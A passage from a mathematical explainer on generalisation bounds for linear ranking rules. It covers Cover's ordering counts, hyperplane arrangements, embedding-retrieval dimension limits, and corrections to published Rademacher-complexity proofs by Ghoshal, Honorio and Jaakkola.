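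The m new hyperplanes don't create further cells by crossing each other. Where the new candidate ties with two old ones, those two also tie with each other, so two new hyperplanes can meet only on an old hyperplane, never inside an old cell. Each new hyperplane adds Q(m, d − 1) cells, which gives the recurrence.

| Candidates m | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All m! orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
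| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |
| 10 | 2 | 90 | 1,742 | 18,990 | 3,628,800 |

Once d is at least m − 1, every order is possible. Applying the recurrence repeatedly gives a closed form,

$$Q(m,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}S_k ,$$

where S_k is the sum of all products of k different numbers from the set {2, 3, …, m − 1}, and S₀ = 1. For five candidates and three features, S₁ = 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 and S₂ = 6 + 8 + 12 = 26, so Q(5, 3) = 2(1 + 9 + 26) = 72.

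Cover also expresses the formula in terms of m − 2 coin flips, with probabilities of heads 1/3, 1/4, …, 1/m. The share of all m! orders that a linear rule can produce equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 tails. Most of these coins nearly always land tails, so the share stays tiny until d is close to m. With 100 candidates, a rule needs about 95 features to be able to produce half of all orders.

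### The number is fixed but the orders are not

Cover gives two examples with four candidates and two features. In the first, the candidates are the corners of a quadrilateral, and each comes first for some w. In the second, three candidates form a triangle and the fourth lies inside it. The inner candidate's score is a weighted average of the other three scores, so it can never be the highest or the lowest. Each arrangement allows 12 of the 24 orders. For the triangle, these are the 12 orders in which the inner candidate is second or third. For the quadrilateral, the excluded orders include those in which both ends of one diagonal score higher than both ends of the other. These orders are impossible because the diagonals cross, and the score at the crossing point is a weighted average of the two end scores of each diagonal.

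Cover's definition of general position requires that no three points lie on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to dimension d − 1. This is slightly too weak to guarantee the maximum number of orders. The corners of a square meet the requirement for d = 2, but opposite sides are parallel, so their ties fall on the same line in weight space. This leaves four distinct lines instead of six, and 8 orders instead of 12. Kamiya, Takemura and Tokushige (2010), in *Application of Arrangement Theory to Unfolding Models*, use a condition that excludes such cases. For any d pairs of candidates, if the segments joining each pair form no closed loop, the d difference vectors must be linearly independent.

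The exact condition doesn't matter for an upper bound. *Ordering points by linear functionals* (Edelman, 2002) showed that special positions can only lower the count, so Q(m, d) is an upper limit for every data set. The count can be far lower when, for example, all the candidates lie on one line in feature space, because every pair then ties on the same hyperplane and only two orderings are possible.

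### Ranking by distance

Psychologists had studied such counts before Cover. Bennett (1956) and Bennett and Hays (1960) wanted to infer from people's rankings how many attributes lay behind them. In Bennett and Hays's "unfolding" model, each person has an ideal point and ranks objects by their distance from it. Cover's formula also applies to this model. The squared distance from x to an ideal point p is |p|² − 2⟨p, x⟩ + |x|². The first term is the same for every candidate, and the rest is linear in x and one extra feature, |x|². So m points in d dimensions have at most Q(m, d + 1) distance orders. The same method works for any fixed transformation of the features, but not if a parameter chosen in training enters the score nonlinearly, such as an exponent.

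Good and Tideman found the exact maximum for distance orders in 1977. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, state it as s(m, m) + s(m, m − 1) + … + s(m, m − d), where the Stirling number s(m, k) counts the permutations of m objects that have exactly k cycles. Cover wrote that he had found no natural expression for Q in terms of these numbers. There is one, because s(m, m − k) = S_k + S_{k−1}:

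$$Q(m,d)=2\big[s(m,m-d+1)+s(m,m-d+3)+\cdots\big],$$

with the sum continuing in steps of two for as long as the second argument is at most m. For ten candidates and three features, this is 2(870 + 1) = 1,742.

### How fast the count grows

The closed form also gives the growth rate. If we expand the k-th power of 2 + 3 + … + (m − 1), every product of k different numbers appears k! times, alongside other positive terms. The sum inside is less than m²/2, so S_k is at most (m²/2)^k/k!, and

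$$Q(m,d)\le 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{1}{k!}\left(\frac{m^2}{2}\right)^{k}.$$

For fixed d and large m, the last term dominates, and Q(m, d) is close to 2(m²/2)^(d−1)/(d − 1)!. The exponent of m is 2(d − 1) because there are about m²/2 hyperplanes and, in general position, any d − 1 of them meet in a line. With 1,000 candidates and 10 features, Q(m, d) is about 10⁴⁶, out of about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders.

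Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the same growth for distance orders and use it to derive a lower bound on the number of answers needed to learn a person's ranking. Each answer to "do you prefer x or y?" provides at most one bit, so finding one ranking among about m^(2d) takes at least about 2d log₂ m answers. Their algorithm skips questions already settled by earlier answers and needs a constant multiple of d log m answers on average. Ordinary sorting, which ignores the features, needs about m log₂ m.

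### Counting patterns over n lists

A training set has n lists with at most r candidates each, and an ordering pattern consists of the orders within all n lists. To bound the number of patterns, N_S, we pool the candidates into one list of at most nr. By Cover's theorem, linear scoring rules can order this list in at most Q(nr, d) ways. The order of the pooled list determines the order within every training list, so N_S is also at most Q(nr, d).

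Pooling counts too much, because it also compares candidates from different lists. No loss depends on whether a document for one query scores higher than a document for another query. Only the pairs within a list matter, and there are

$$h=\frac{n\,r(r-1)}{2}$$

of these. The pattern count is at most the number of cells that their h hyperplanes can form. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the answer to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who proved the general case. For h hyperplanes through the origin in general position, the number of cells is the right-hand side of

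$$N_S\le 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{h-1}{k}.$$

This formula also follows from a recurrence. When a new hyperplane is added, the h existing hyperplanes cut it into pieces, and each piece adds one cell. The number of added cells is therefore the count for h hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions. Kamiya and colleagues use a simpler upper bound, 2(e(h − 1)/(d − 1))^(d−1), which applies when 2 ≤ d ≤ h.

For two lists with two candidates each and two features, pooling gives Q(4, 2) = 12, but there are only two pairs within lists, and their two lines through the origin make 4 cells. The difference grows with the number of lists. Here are the counts for 1,000 lists with 100 candidates each and 10 features.

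| Method | Hyperplanes | Patterns, at most | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every order in every list, (r!)ⁿ | – | 10^157,970 | 363,739 |
| Pooled candidates | 5.0 billion | 10^82 | 188.9 |
| Pairs within lists | 4.95 million | 10^55 | 126.6 |

Pooling the lists uses about n²r²/2 hyperplanes, while counting within lists uses about nr²/2. The number of cells grows like the (d − 1)-th power of the number of hyperplanes, so pooling gives about n^(d−1) times as many cells, which is a factor of 10²⁷ here. Generalisation bounds use the logarithm of the number of cells, which is a third smaller when counting within lists.

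The within-list formula still overcounts slightly because the hyperplanes of one list are not in general position: if A ties with B and B with C, then A also ties with C. For a single list with ten candidates and three features, the formula gives 1,982 instead of Cover's 1,742. The relative overcount shrinks for longer lists. For distance orders in the plane, Carbonero and colleagues show that the ratio of the two kinds of count tends to 1.

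### Sparse weights, ties and losses that read only the top

Some training methods set most weights to zero. If at most s of the d features have non-zero weights, we can first choose which s features to use and then count the patterns for those alone:

$$N_S\le\binom ds\cdot 2\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}\binom{h-1}{k}.$$

If the rule may use any 10 of 1,000 features, choosing them adds 53.9 to the logarithm, for a total of 180.6 in the example above. That is still far less than the total when all 1,000 weights may be non-zero, which is about 9,495.

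Ties can add patterns. A weight vector on a hyperplane belongs to no cell, and a fixed convention for ties may produce an order that no cell has. For example, the zero vector gives every candidate the same score, so a convention that keeps tied candidates in their original order returns every list unchanged. To be safe, we can count each piece of a boundary between cells as a separate pattern. A k-dimensional piece lies where d − k hyperplanes meet. Cover and Efron show that the remaining hyperplanes cut each such intersection into as many pieces as h − d + k hyperplanes make in k dimensions. When h is large, including the boundary pieces multiplies the count by about 2^(d−1). This raises the logarithm from 126.6 to 132.9 in the example with 10 features.

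A loss that depends only on the top candidate needs fewer patterns, because it does not change when w crosses between cells with the same winner. With two features, each candidate wins on at most one arc as w turns through a full circle, so the winner of one list changes at most r times. The winners of all n lists together change at most nr times, which allows at most nr patterns, compared with up to nr(r − 1) for full orders. For 1,000 lists with 100 candidates each, that is 100,000 instead of 9.9 million. With more features there is no equally simple formula, but the count for full orders remains an upper bound.

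### The same geometry in embedding search

So far, w has been the same for every query. Many search systems instead use an embedding model to turn each document and each query into a vector of d numbers, then return the documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query's vector. Here the query's vector is w, and the document vectors are fixed in advance. All possible queries together can therefore produce at most Q(m, d) rankings of m documents, however good the model is.

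Researchers at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University applied this idea to sets of relevant documents. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ask how large d must be if every set of k documents is to be the top k for some query. The number of possible top-k sets is hard to bound tightly, so they add the requirement that the k documents beat all others by a score gap of at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. Take two different sets and a document from each that is not in the other. The two queries must rank these documents in opposite orders, each with a gap of 2γ, and this forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors then don't overlap, and all of them fit into a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes gives

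$$\binom mk\le\left(1+\frac1\gamma\right)^{d}.$$

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, d must be at least 12 when k = 2, at least 425 when k = 100, and at least 3,296 when k = 1,000. The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

The required dimension grows with the number of documents only when a margin is required. Without a margin, comparing the growth of Q(m, d) with the roughly m^k/k! sets of size k shows only that d must be at least k/2 + 1 for large m. Wang, Yin and colleagues prove in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that the dimension needed is proportional to k, whatever the number of documents. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* a construction from 1985 that needs 2k + 1 dimensions, but the margin they can guarantee for it is only about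 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for 1,000 documents and k = 2. They also prove that the best possible margin, which is of order 1/√k, needs a dimension of order k log(m/k), which grows only logarithmically with the number of documents.

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit without text, adjusting the document and query vectors directly until every pair of documents was some query's top two. From small cases they extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions would suffice for about 4 million documents and 4,096 for about 250 million. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the test with a different training loss and needed close to 5 dimensions, the theoretical minimum for k = 2, almost regardless of the number of documents, so the extrapolation reflects the training loss more than the geometry.

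A third test used real embedding models on LIMIT, a dataset that Weller and colleagues built from 50,000 short documents describing what people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a certain thing. Exactly two documents are relevant to each query, and these pairs cover nearly all possible pairs of 46 documents. According to *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, the best embedding model had 19 percent of the relevant documents in its top 100 results, while BM25, an older method based on matching keywords, had nearly 90 percent. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats the embedding models' failure as evidence of a limit on what single vectors can represent. Weller and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt this, because the embedding models also failed on a version with only the 46 relevant documents, which freely adjusted vectors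 solved in 12 dimensions.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched for a vector for each query that would rank the relevant documents above all others. On nearly all of 20 datasets, such vectors could retrieve at least 95 percent of the relevant documents, so the document vectors allowed good rankings. The models' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50 percent. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning, two fine-tuned models failed to generalise, finding over 95 percent of the relevant documents for their training queries but under 25 percent for new ones.

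The geometric limit can still matter for other tasks. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". It proves that some sets of comparisons fit perfectly in D dimensions, but that embeddings with less than a certain constant fraction of D dimensions can reach only about 50 percent accuracy, the same as random guessing. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) construct queries and documents for which single vectors need exponential size to rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one. Polynomial size is enough for the same task if each text can have several vectors.

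## How does the number of orderings enter the bound?

The number of orderings enters the bound through its logarithm. If a class of scoring rules can produce N_S ordering patterns on n training lists, then with high probability every rule in the class has a generalisation gap of at most √(2 ln N_S/n), plus a small term for the chance of an unlucky training set. For a linear rule with d features and at most r candidates per list, ln N_S is at most roughly (d − 1) ln(nr²). The bound therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows, even though there are infinitely many weight vectors.

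### From ordering patterns to a guarantee

Hold the training set fixed. Weight vectors with the same ordering pattern have the same loss on every training list, so the class has at most N_S different loss vectors. It may have fewer, because different orders can have equal losses. For any sequence of signs, the supremum in the empirical Rademacher complexity is then the largest of finitely many numbers:

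$$\sup_{w}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(w,z_i)=\max_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i a_i,\qquad |A|\le N_S ,$$

where A is the set of loss vectors. Massart's lemma, in its centred form, bounds the average of this maximum by √(ln N_S/(2n)). The general theorem doubles the complexity and adds its last term. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every w satisfies

$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N_S}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

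For linear rules, the pairs within lists give at most nr²/2 tie hyperplanes, and the simple bound on their number of cells turns this into a formula in n, r, d and δ:

$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+\sqrt{\frac2n\left[\ln 2+(d-1)\ln\frac{e\,n\,r^2}{2(d-1)}\right]}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The formula holds only when d is at least 2 and at most the number of pairs. It doesn't depend on the size of the weights, the scale of the features or the training method, so multiplying every feature by 1,000 or using a different surrogate loss doesn't change its value. But the features must be fixed before the training lists are drawn.

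For smooth losses, learning theorists usually avoid counting by using Talagrand's contraction lemma. Sutherland proves this lemma in *Rademacher Complexity* (2025). If the loss changes at most M times as fast as the prediction, then the complexity of the losses is at most M times the complexity of the predictions. An order-based loss can jump from 0 to 1 when two scores cross, however little the scores change, so no finite M works. A classifier's 0/1 loss has the same problem, and Sutherland uses counting for that loss in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (2025).

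Ties add no orderings if we break them with a second linear score whose weights u are chosen in advance to leave no ties. The resulting order is the one that w + εu produces for small enough ε > 0. Since w + εu lies inside a cell, we have already counted that order.

Sonoda and colleagues verified the bound for countable classes, and the same convention extends it to all weight vectors. For any weight vector w, there is a sequence of rational vectors that eventually order any given list exactly as w does. The largest gap over the countably many rational vectors therefore equals the largest gap over all vectors.

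The cell count holds for every possible training set, so the last term can also shrink to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) similarly uses other estimates that hold for every sample.

### A worked example

With 10,000 lists of 20 candidates each, 10 features and δ = 0.05, nr²/2 is 2,000,000 and the logarithm of e × 2,000,000/9 is 13.31. Multiplying by 9 and adding ln 2 gives 120.5, so the complexity term is √(2 × 120.5/10,000) = 0.155. The last term is 0.041, so the bound on the gap is 0.196. If the learned rule has an average loss of 0.20 on the training lists, its population risk is at most about 0.40.

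We can also pool all 200,000 candidates into one list. Cover's count Q(nr, d) is at most (nr)^(2(d−1)), whose logarithm is 219.7, so the complexity term is 0.210 and the bound is 0.250. With exact counts instead of these simple formulas, the two bounds are 0.194 and 0.241. Using the smaller last term lowers the 0.194 to 0.166.

The next table changes one number at a time and uses the simple formulas.

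| Setting | Pooled count | Pairs within lists |
|---|---|---|
| n = 10,000, r = 20, d = 10 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
| n = 1,000 | 0.726 | 0.576 |
| n = 100,000 | 0.085 | 0.066 |
| r = 200 | 0.269 | 0.221 |
| r = 10¹² | 0.405 | 0.377 |
| d = 100 | 0.736 | 0.506 |
| d = 1,000 | above 1 | above 1 |

The list length r has little effect on the bound because it appears only inside the logarithm. With a trillion candidates per list, the bound is only about twice as large as with 20. This makes the bound suitable for parsing, where the number of parse trees grows exponentially with sentence length. The logarithm then grows in proportion to sentence length, and the complexity term grows roughly with the square root of sentence length.

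The number of features matters much more, since d − 1 multiplies the logarithm. With 10,000 lists and 1,000 features, both bounds are vacuous. More lists help at a rate slightly slower than 1/√n, because n also appears inside the logarithm. Bringing the within-list bound down to 0.05 takes about 180,000 lists.

Many losses, such as NDCG, let us count fewer orderings. NDCG depends only on the grade in each position, so swapping two documents with the same grade doesn't change it, and only pairs with different grades need a hyperplane. If each list has one relevant document and 19 equally irrelevant ones, 19 pairs per list matter instead of 190, and the exact bound falls from 0.194 to 0.180.

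### Why a union bound over the observed orderings is invalid

Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a rule fixed before the training lists are drawn. We therefore can't shorten the argument by choosing one weight vector from each cell, applying the inequality to each of these N_S vectors, and combining the results with the union bound. The cells depend on the training lists, so the vectors chosen from them do too. In the example, this invalid argument would limit the gap to 0.08, about half of the valid bound of 0.166.

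Even a correct bound for the chosen vectors wouldn't cover the other vectors in their cells, because vectors in one cell have the same empirical risk but may have infinitely many different population risks. In the earlier search example, (2, 1) and (4, 1) both produce the order A, B, C, so they have the same empirical risk on that query. A new query might have documents D, with features 0.6 and 0.2, and E, with features 0.5 and 0.5. With (2, 1), D scores 1.4 and E scores 1.5. With (4, 1), D scores 2.6 and E scores 2.5. The two vectors order D and E differently, so their population risks can differ.

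The conclusion of the short argument can also be false. Suppose there are a million equally likely queries, each with one relevant and one irrelevant document. Each query has its own feature, which is 1 for its relevant document and 0 for all other documents. After 1,000 training queries are drawn, a linear rule gives their features a weight of +1 and all other features a weight of −1. This rule ranks every training query correctly and every other query wrongly, so its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is at least 0.999. The training queries allow at most 2^1,000 ordering patterns, for which the short argument limits the gap between the two risks to 0.59. The rule exceeds that limit for every possible training set. The valid theorem gives a limit above 1 here, which holds but provides no information.

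### How random signs repair the argument

In the valid proof, we count orderings only after removing the population risk. We use the ghost sample and random swaps to bound the expected largest gap by signed sums of losses on the training lists. Because the signs are independent of the lists, we can then hold the lists fixed and treat only the signs as random. The set of loss vectors does not depend on the signs, so it is fixed and finite, as Massart's lemma requires. Vectors from the same cell are now interchangeable because the calculation no longer involves their losses on new lists.

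Making the argument valid puts a factor of 2 in front of the complexity, so the theorem's leading term is exactly twice the invalid argument's √(ln N_S/(2n)).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's older route counts patterns on the training lists and the ghost lists together. It replaces a gap of t with a difference of t/2 between the two samples, at the cost of doubling the probability. *Statistical Learning Theory* gives a modern version with random swaps. Fix the combined 2n lists and decide by coin flips which member of each pair belongs to which sample. For one fixed loss vector on the 2n lists, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of such a difference to exp(−nt²/8). The union bound over all loss vectors is legitimate here, because the combined lists determine these vectors before anyone flips a coin. Therefore

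$$P\big(\text{some } w \text{ has } R(w)-\hat R(w)\ge t\big)\le 2\,N_{2n}\,e^{-nt^2/8},$$

where N₂ₙ is the largest pattern count possible on 2n lists.

In the worked example, this limits the gap to 0.32. Doubling the number of lists has little effect, raising the logarithm of the exact count only from 118.0 to 124.2. Most of the loss comes from detecting a difference of t/2 instead of t, which doubles the leading term. The Rademacher proof works with expectations, so it avoids this halving. It also takes a separate supremum for each of the two samples, so it needs the count for only n lists.

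*Statistical Learning Theory* also describes a version that replaces the worst-case count with the expected number of patterns on 2n random lists. The expected number can be much smaller if the distribution is favourable, but computing it requires knowing the distribution, which is unknown. The pattern count N_S depends only on the training set, so one can in principle compute it.

For yes-or-no classifiers, the usual way to bound the count is through the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. Sauer's lemma says that a class with VC dimension v can label N points in at most

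$$\binom N0+\binom N1+\dots+\binom Nv$$

ways. Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, teach the lemma together with the double-sample argument. It applies to linear scoring rules as well, because "does x score higher than y?" is a yes-or-no question about the difference x − y, and linear rules without a constant term have VC dimension d. For the 1.9 million pairs in the example, the logarithm of Sauer's count is 129.5, compared with 118.0 for the hyperplane count. The hyperplane count is smaller because it uses the geometry of linear rules, while Sauer's lemma must hold for every class with the same VC dimension.

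### Ghoshal and Honorio's theorem

A published bound of this kind concerns rules that add random noise to their scores. Ghoshal and Honorio (2018), in *Learning Maximum-A-Posteriori Perturbation Models for Structured Prediction in Polynomial Time*, study structured prediction, in which the candidates are objects such as parse trees or image segmentations. Their rule computes a linear score for each candidate, adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, and returns the candidate with the highest total. With noise of scale β, it returns candidate y with probability

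$$\frac{\exp(\langle w,\varphi(x,y)\rangle/\beta)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\langle w,\varphi(x,y')\rangle/\beta)} ,$$

where φ(x, y) is the feature vector of candidate y for input x. The loss on a list is the probability of returning a wrong candidate. At most s of the d weights may be non-zero.

| Symbol in the paper | Meaning here |
|---|---|
| m | n, the number of training lists |
| 𝒴(x) | the candidates for input x, at most r of them |
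| ℝ^(d,s) | weight vectors with at most s non-zero weights out of d |
| γ_y | the noise added to the score of candidate y |
| L(w, 𝒟) and L(w, S) | R(w) and R̂(w) |

In this notation, their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every such weight vector satisfies

$$R(w)\le\hat R(w)+2\sqrt{\frac{s\,(\ln d+2\ln(nr))}{n}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The proof begins with the general Rademacher theorem, which supplies the last term and leaves 2Rad_S to bound. The next step removes β, which may depend on n and w, by dividing all noisy scores by it. This doesn't change which score is highest, and w/β has the same non-zero positions as w, so it is enough to consider all s-sparse vectors with noise of scale 1.

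The loss at this point depends on more than the order of the noiseless scores. The vectors w and 2w give the same order, but the noise matters less with 2w. If there are two candidates and the correct one leads by 1 under w, then with β = 1 the rule returns it with probability 0.73 under w and 0.88 under 2w. The loss takes infinitely many values, so Massart's lemma doesn't apply to it directly.

Ghoshal and Honorio solve this by moving the average over the noise outside the supremum. This can only increase the expression, because we may then choose a different w for each draw of the noise. Inside the average, the noise values are fixed numbers and the loss is 1 if the top candidate is wrong and 0 otherwise. That loss depends only on the order of the noisy scores. (The printed proof attaches the noise terms to ranks instead of candidates, a slip in the indices that doesn't affect the argument.)

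They then count the orders. There are at most d^s ways to choose which s features have non-zero weights, and for each choice they allow (nr)^(2s) orders of the pooled candidates, citing Bennett, Bennett and Hays, and Cover. For a linear score with s features and no noise, the exponent would be 2(s − 1). The noise accounts for the difference because it acts as one more feature:

$$\langle w,\varphi\rangle+\gamma=\big\langle (w,1),(\varphi,\gamma)\big\rangle .$$

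A noisy score is thus a linear score with s + 1 features, so Cover's count gives at most Q(nr, s + 1) ≤ (nr)^(2s) orders. This bound is slightly too high because the weight of the extra feature is always 1. The exact maximum is Good and Tideman's number for distance orders, where the squared length of a candidate's feature vector also has a fixed weight.

The last line applies Massart's lemma to at most N = d^s(nr)^(2s) loss vectors, and Ghoshal and Honorio write the result as √(ln N/n). The plain form of the lemma gives a larger bound, √(2 ln N/n), so it doesn't justify their constant. The centred form gives √(ln N/(2n)), so their theorem is correct and its complexity term can be reduced by a factor of √2.

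This repair depends on the choice of centre. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Rademacher Complexity*, states Massart's lemma using the largest distance of any vector from the mean of all the vectors. With losses between 0 and 1, that distance can be close to √n, for example if one rule fails on every list and thousands of others never fail. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry, as in the centred form above, avoids this.

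With s = d = 10 and the other numbers of the worked example, the theorem as printed bounds the gap by 0.37. Centring lowers this to 0.27. Since all ten features are used, there is no subset of features to choose and the factor d^s can be dropped. Dropping it and comparing candidates only within lists lowers the bound to 0.20. The bound without noise was 0.194.

Ghoshal and Honorio's experiments used only 100 training examples. In one, the task was to choose 4 elements out of 15, which gives 1,365 candidates. One feature for each pair of elements gives 105 features, of which about 10 had non-zero weights in the rule that generated the data. For δ = 0.05, the theorem limits the gap to 3.8 and the sharpened version limits it to 2.4, so both bounds are vacuous. Ghoshal and Honorio instead use the theorem to show that minimising the empirical loss is consistent, meaning that the population risk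 of the learned rule approaches the lowest risk in the class as n grows.

### If every ranking is allowed

The logarithm stays small only because the same few weights rank every list. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) analyses a class without this restriction. It studies collective decision-making, in settings such as juries, legislatures and the training of language models on human preferences. Each of a finite set of issues has N possible outcomes. A mechanism takes a sample of pairs, each containing an issue and one person's ranking of its outcomes, and chooses a ranking for every issue. In this field, a "scoring rule" measures how well a chosen ranking agrees with a person's ranking.

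If any ranking is allowed on any issue, then with k issues there are (N!)^k possible choices. Qiu applies Massart's lemma to this number. Since ln N! is at most N ln N, a sample of size

$$\frac{c}{\varepsilon^2}\left(kN\ln N+\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

is enough, for some constant c, to bring the average score of the selected rankings within 2ε of the best possible. The requirement grows in proportion to the number of issues and slightly faster than in proportion to the number of outcomes. For one issue, raising the number of outcomes from 20 to 2,000 increases ln N! from 42 to about 13,200. In the worked example with linear rules, the same change in r adds only 83 to the logarithm.

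A class that can put each query's documents in any order can't generalise to search queries it has never seen. With n training queries of 20 documents each, the logarithm of the number of possible orderings is 42.3n, so the complexity term is 9.2 for every n. Qiu's guarantee works because there are finitely many issues and they recur in the sample.

Fixing the issues in advance also makes the plain union bound valid, because two rules that produce the same ranking on every issue have the same population risk, and the list of possible combinations of rankings doesn't depend on the sample. Suppose there are 50 issues with 20 outcomes each, losses between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05. If every ranking is allowed, the logarithm of the number of combinations is 2,117, and limiting the gap to 0.05 takes about 424,000 sampled pairs.

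Qiu notes that knowing how the issues are related could reduce the number of pairs needed. One way to relate the issues is to rank the outcomes by a linear score. With 10 features per outcome, a linear rule can produce at most about e^70 patterns over all 50 issues, so about 15,000 pairs are enough.

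## When is a union bound over orderings added on top of Rademacher complexity?

A union bound over orderings is needed on top of the Rademacher theorem when each ordering has its own random data. This happens if a program trains a scoring rule against a random sample of wrong outputs and the sampling distribution depends on how the weights order the outputs. The Rademacher theorem then gives a bound for all weight vectors that share an ordering, and the union bound extends it to all orderings.

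### Training against a random sample of outputs

Standard training methods for structured prediction search all candidates for the worst error, which is often intractable because the number of candidates is exponential. Researchers in natural-language processing had found that searching a small random set works well in practice. Honorio and Jaakkola (2015), in *Structured Prediction*, set out to explain why.

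In this setting, each feature counts how often some part, such as a link between two words, occurs in the output. Let Δ be the feature vector of the correct output minus that of another output. The correct output outscores the other by ⟨w, Δ⟩, and the other output violates its margin if this score difference is at most ‖Δ‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences in the counts. A distortion between 0 and 1 measures how wrong an output is. The training loss on a list is the largest distortion among the sampled outputs that violate their margins, or 0 if none does.

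The guarantee is for a noisy rule, which multiplies w by a constant and adds Gaussian noise to every weight before scoring. McAllester had already proved a PAC-Bayes bound (a type of guarantee for randomised rules) for this rule, using the largest distortion over all candidates. Honorio and Jaakkola instead use the largest distortion over a sample of candidates. Because training chooses w, they have to bound the sampling error for every w at once.

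### One sample for each ordering

The samples come from a proposal distribution that may depend on w. Honorio and Jaakkola assume that it depends on w only through the order of the candidates' scores. Greedy search meets this assumption. It starts from a random output and makes small changes as long as they raise the score, so it uses w only to determine which of two scores is higher.

Under this assumption, all weight vectors in one cell have the same proposal distributions on the training lists. If at most s of the d weights are non-zero, there are at most N = d^s(nr)^(2s) cells, the same count as in Ghoshal and Honorio's theorem.

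With the training lists fixed, we draw one set of outputs per list for each cell, and all weight vectors in the cell share these sets. By the Rademacher theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ′, the expected training loss (over the draw of outputs) within the cell exceeds the actual training loss by at most twice the complexity within the cell plus 3√(ln(2/δ′)/(2n)).

To cover all cells, set δ′ = δ/(2N). By the union bound, the probability that this limit fails in at least one cell is at most δ/2. The other δ/2 is for the PAC-Bayes bound. Since ln(2/δ′) = ln N + ln(4/δ), the last term becomes

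$$3\sqrt{\frac{s\,(\ln d+2\ln(nr))+\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Honorio and Jaakkola print n instead of 2n in the denominator, which makes their term √2 times larger than necessary.

The Rademacher theorem is still needed because the loss isn't constant within a cell. The vectors w and 2w order all candidates the same way and share the same sampled outputs. But if an output has a required margin of ‖Δ‖₁ = 2 and the correct output leads it by 1.5 under w, the margin is violated under w but not under 2w, where the lead is 3.

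### Why this union bound is valid

The short argument in the previous section failed because the cells depended on the training lists, which were also the source of the randomness. Here the lists are fixed, so the cells and their proposal distributions are known before anyone draws an output. The bound on the sampling error holds for every fixed training set, and therefore for a random one. Only the PAC-Bayes bound covers new lists.

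The sampled sets for different lists have different distributions because the inputs differ. Honorio and Jaakkola note that independence is enough. The ghost-sample argument swaps a list's sampled set only with a second set drawn for the same list, which has the same distribution.

Neither level of the argument applies if the class depends on the sample over which the bound must hold. *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019) and *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) develop tools for that case based on the stability of the training algorithm.

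### A sample size that depends on the weights

The proof has a gap at this point. Honorio and Jaakkola draw

$$n'=\left\lceil\tfrac12\max\left(\frac1{\ln(1/\beta)},\,32\|w\|^2\right)\ln n\right\rceil$$

outputs per list, where β is a constant from one of their assumptions. The number n′ depends on the length of w, so w and 2w may need different numbers of outputs even though they lie in the same cell. The proof nevertheless gives every vector in a cell the same sampled sets and treats n′ as a constant.

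A further union bound over the possible values of n′ closes this gap. The theorem contains the term ‖w‖²/n, so it is vacuous when ‖w‖² exceeds n, and only about 16n ln n sample sizes need to be covered. This adds ln(16n ln n) to the logarithm, which is 14.2 for 10,000 lists. The unnecessary factor of √2 in the printed term more than offsets this addition, so this part of the theorem holds as printed.

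### The complexity within a cell

Honorio and Jaakkola bound the complexity within a cell by treating the n′ sampled outputs separately. This introduces a factor of n′, because the complexity of a maximum of several functions is at most the sum of their complexities. For each output, a linear classifier with at most s non-zero weights determines whether it violates its margin. Massart's lemma and a known bound on the VC dimension of such classifiers then bound the complexity for that output. The VC bound requires 3 ≤ s ≤ 0.45√(d + 1), so the theorem needs at least 44 features.

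The plain form of Massart's lemma gives twice the printed term. The centred form halves this, which matches the printed constant except for the rounding of n′.

The factor n′ is avoidable. Once the outputs are drawn, the loss on every list depends only on which of the n·n′ sampled outputs violate their margins. Each margin condition changes at one hyperplane in weight space, so the number of loss vectors in a cell is at most

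$$\binom ds\sum_{k=0}^{s}\binom{n\,n'}{k} .$$

Massart's lemma uses the logarithm of this number, in which n′ matters little. The count also removes the restriction on s.

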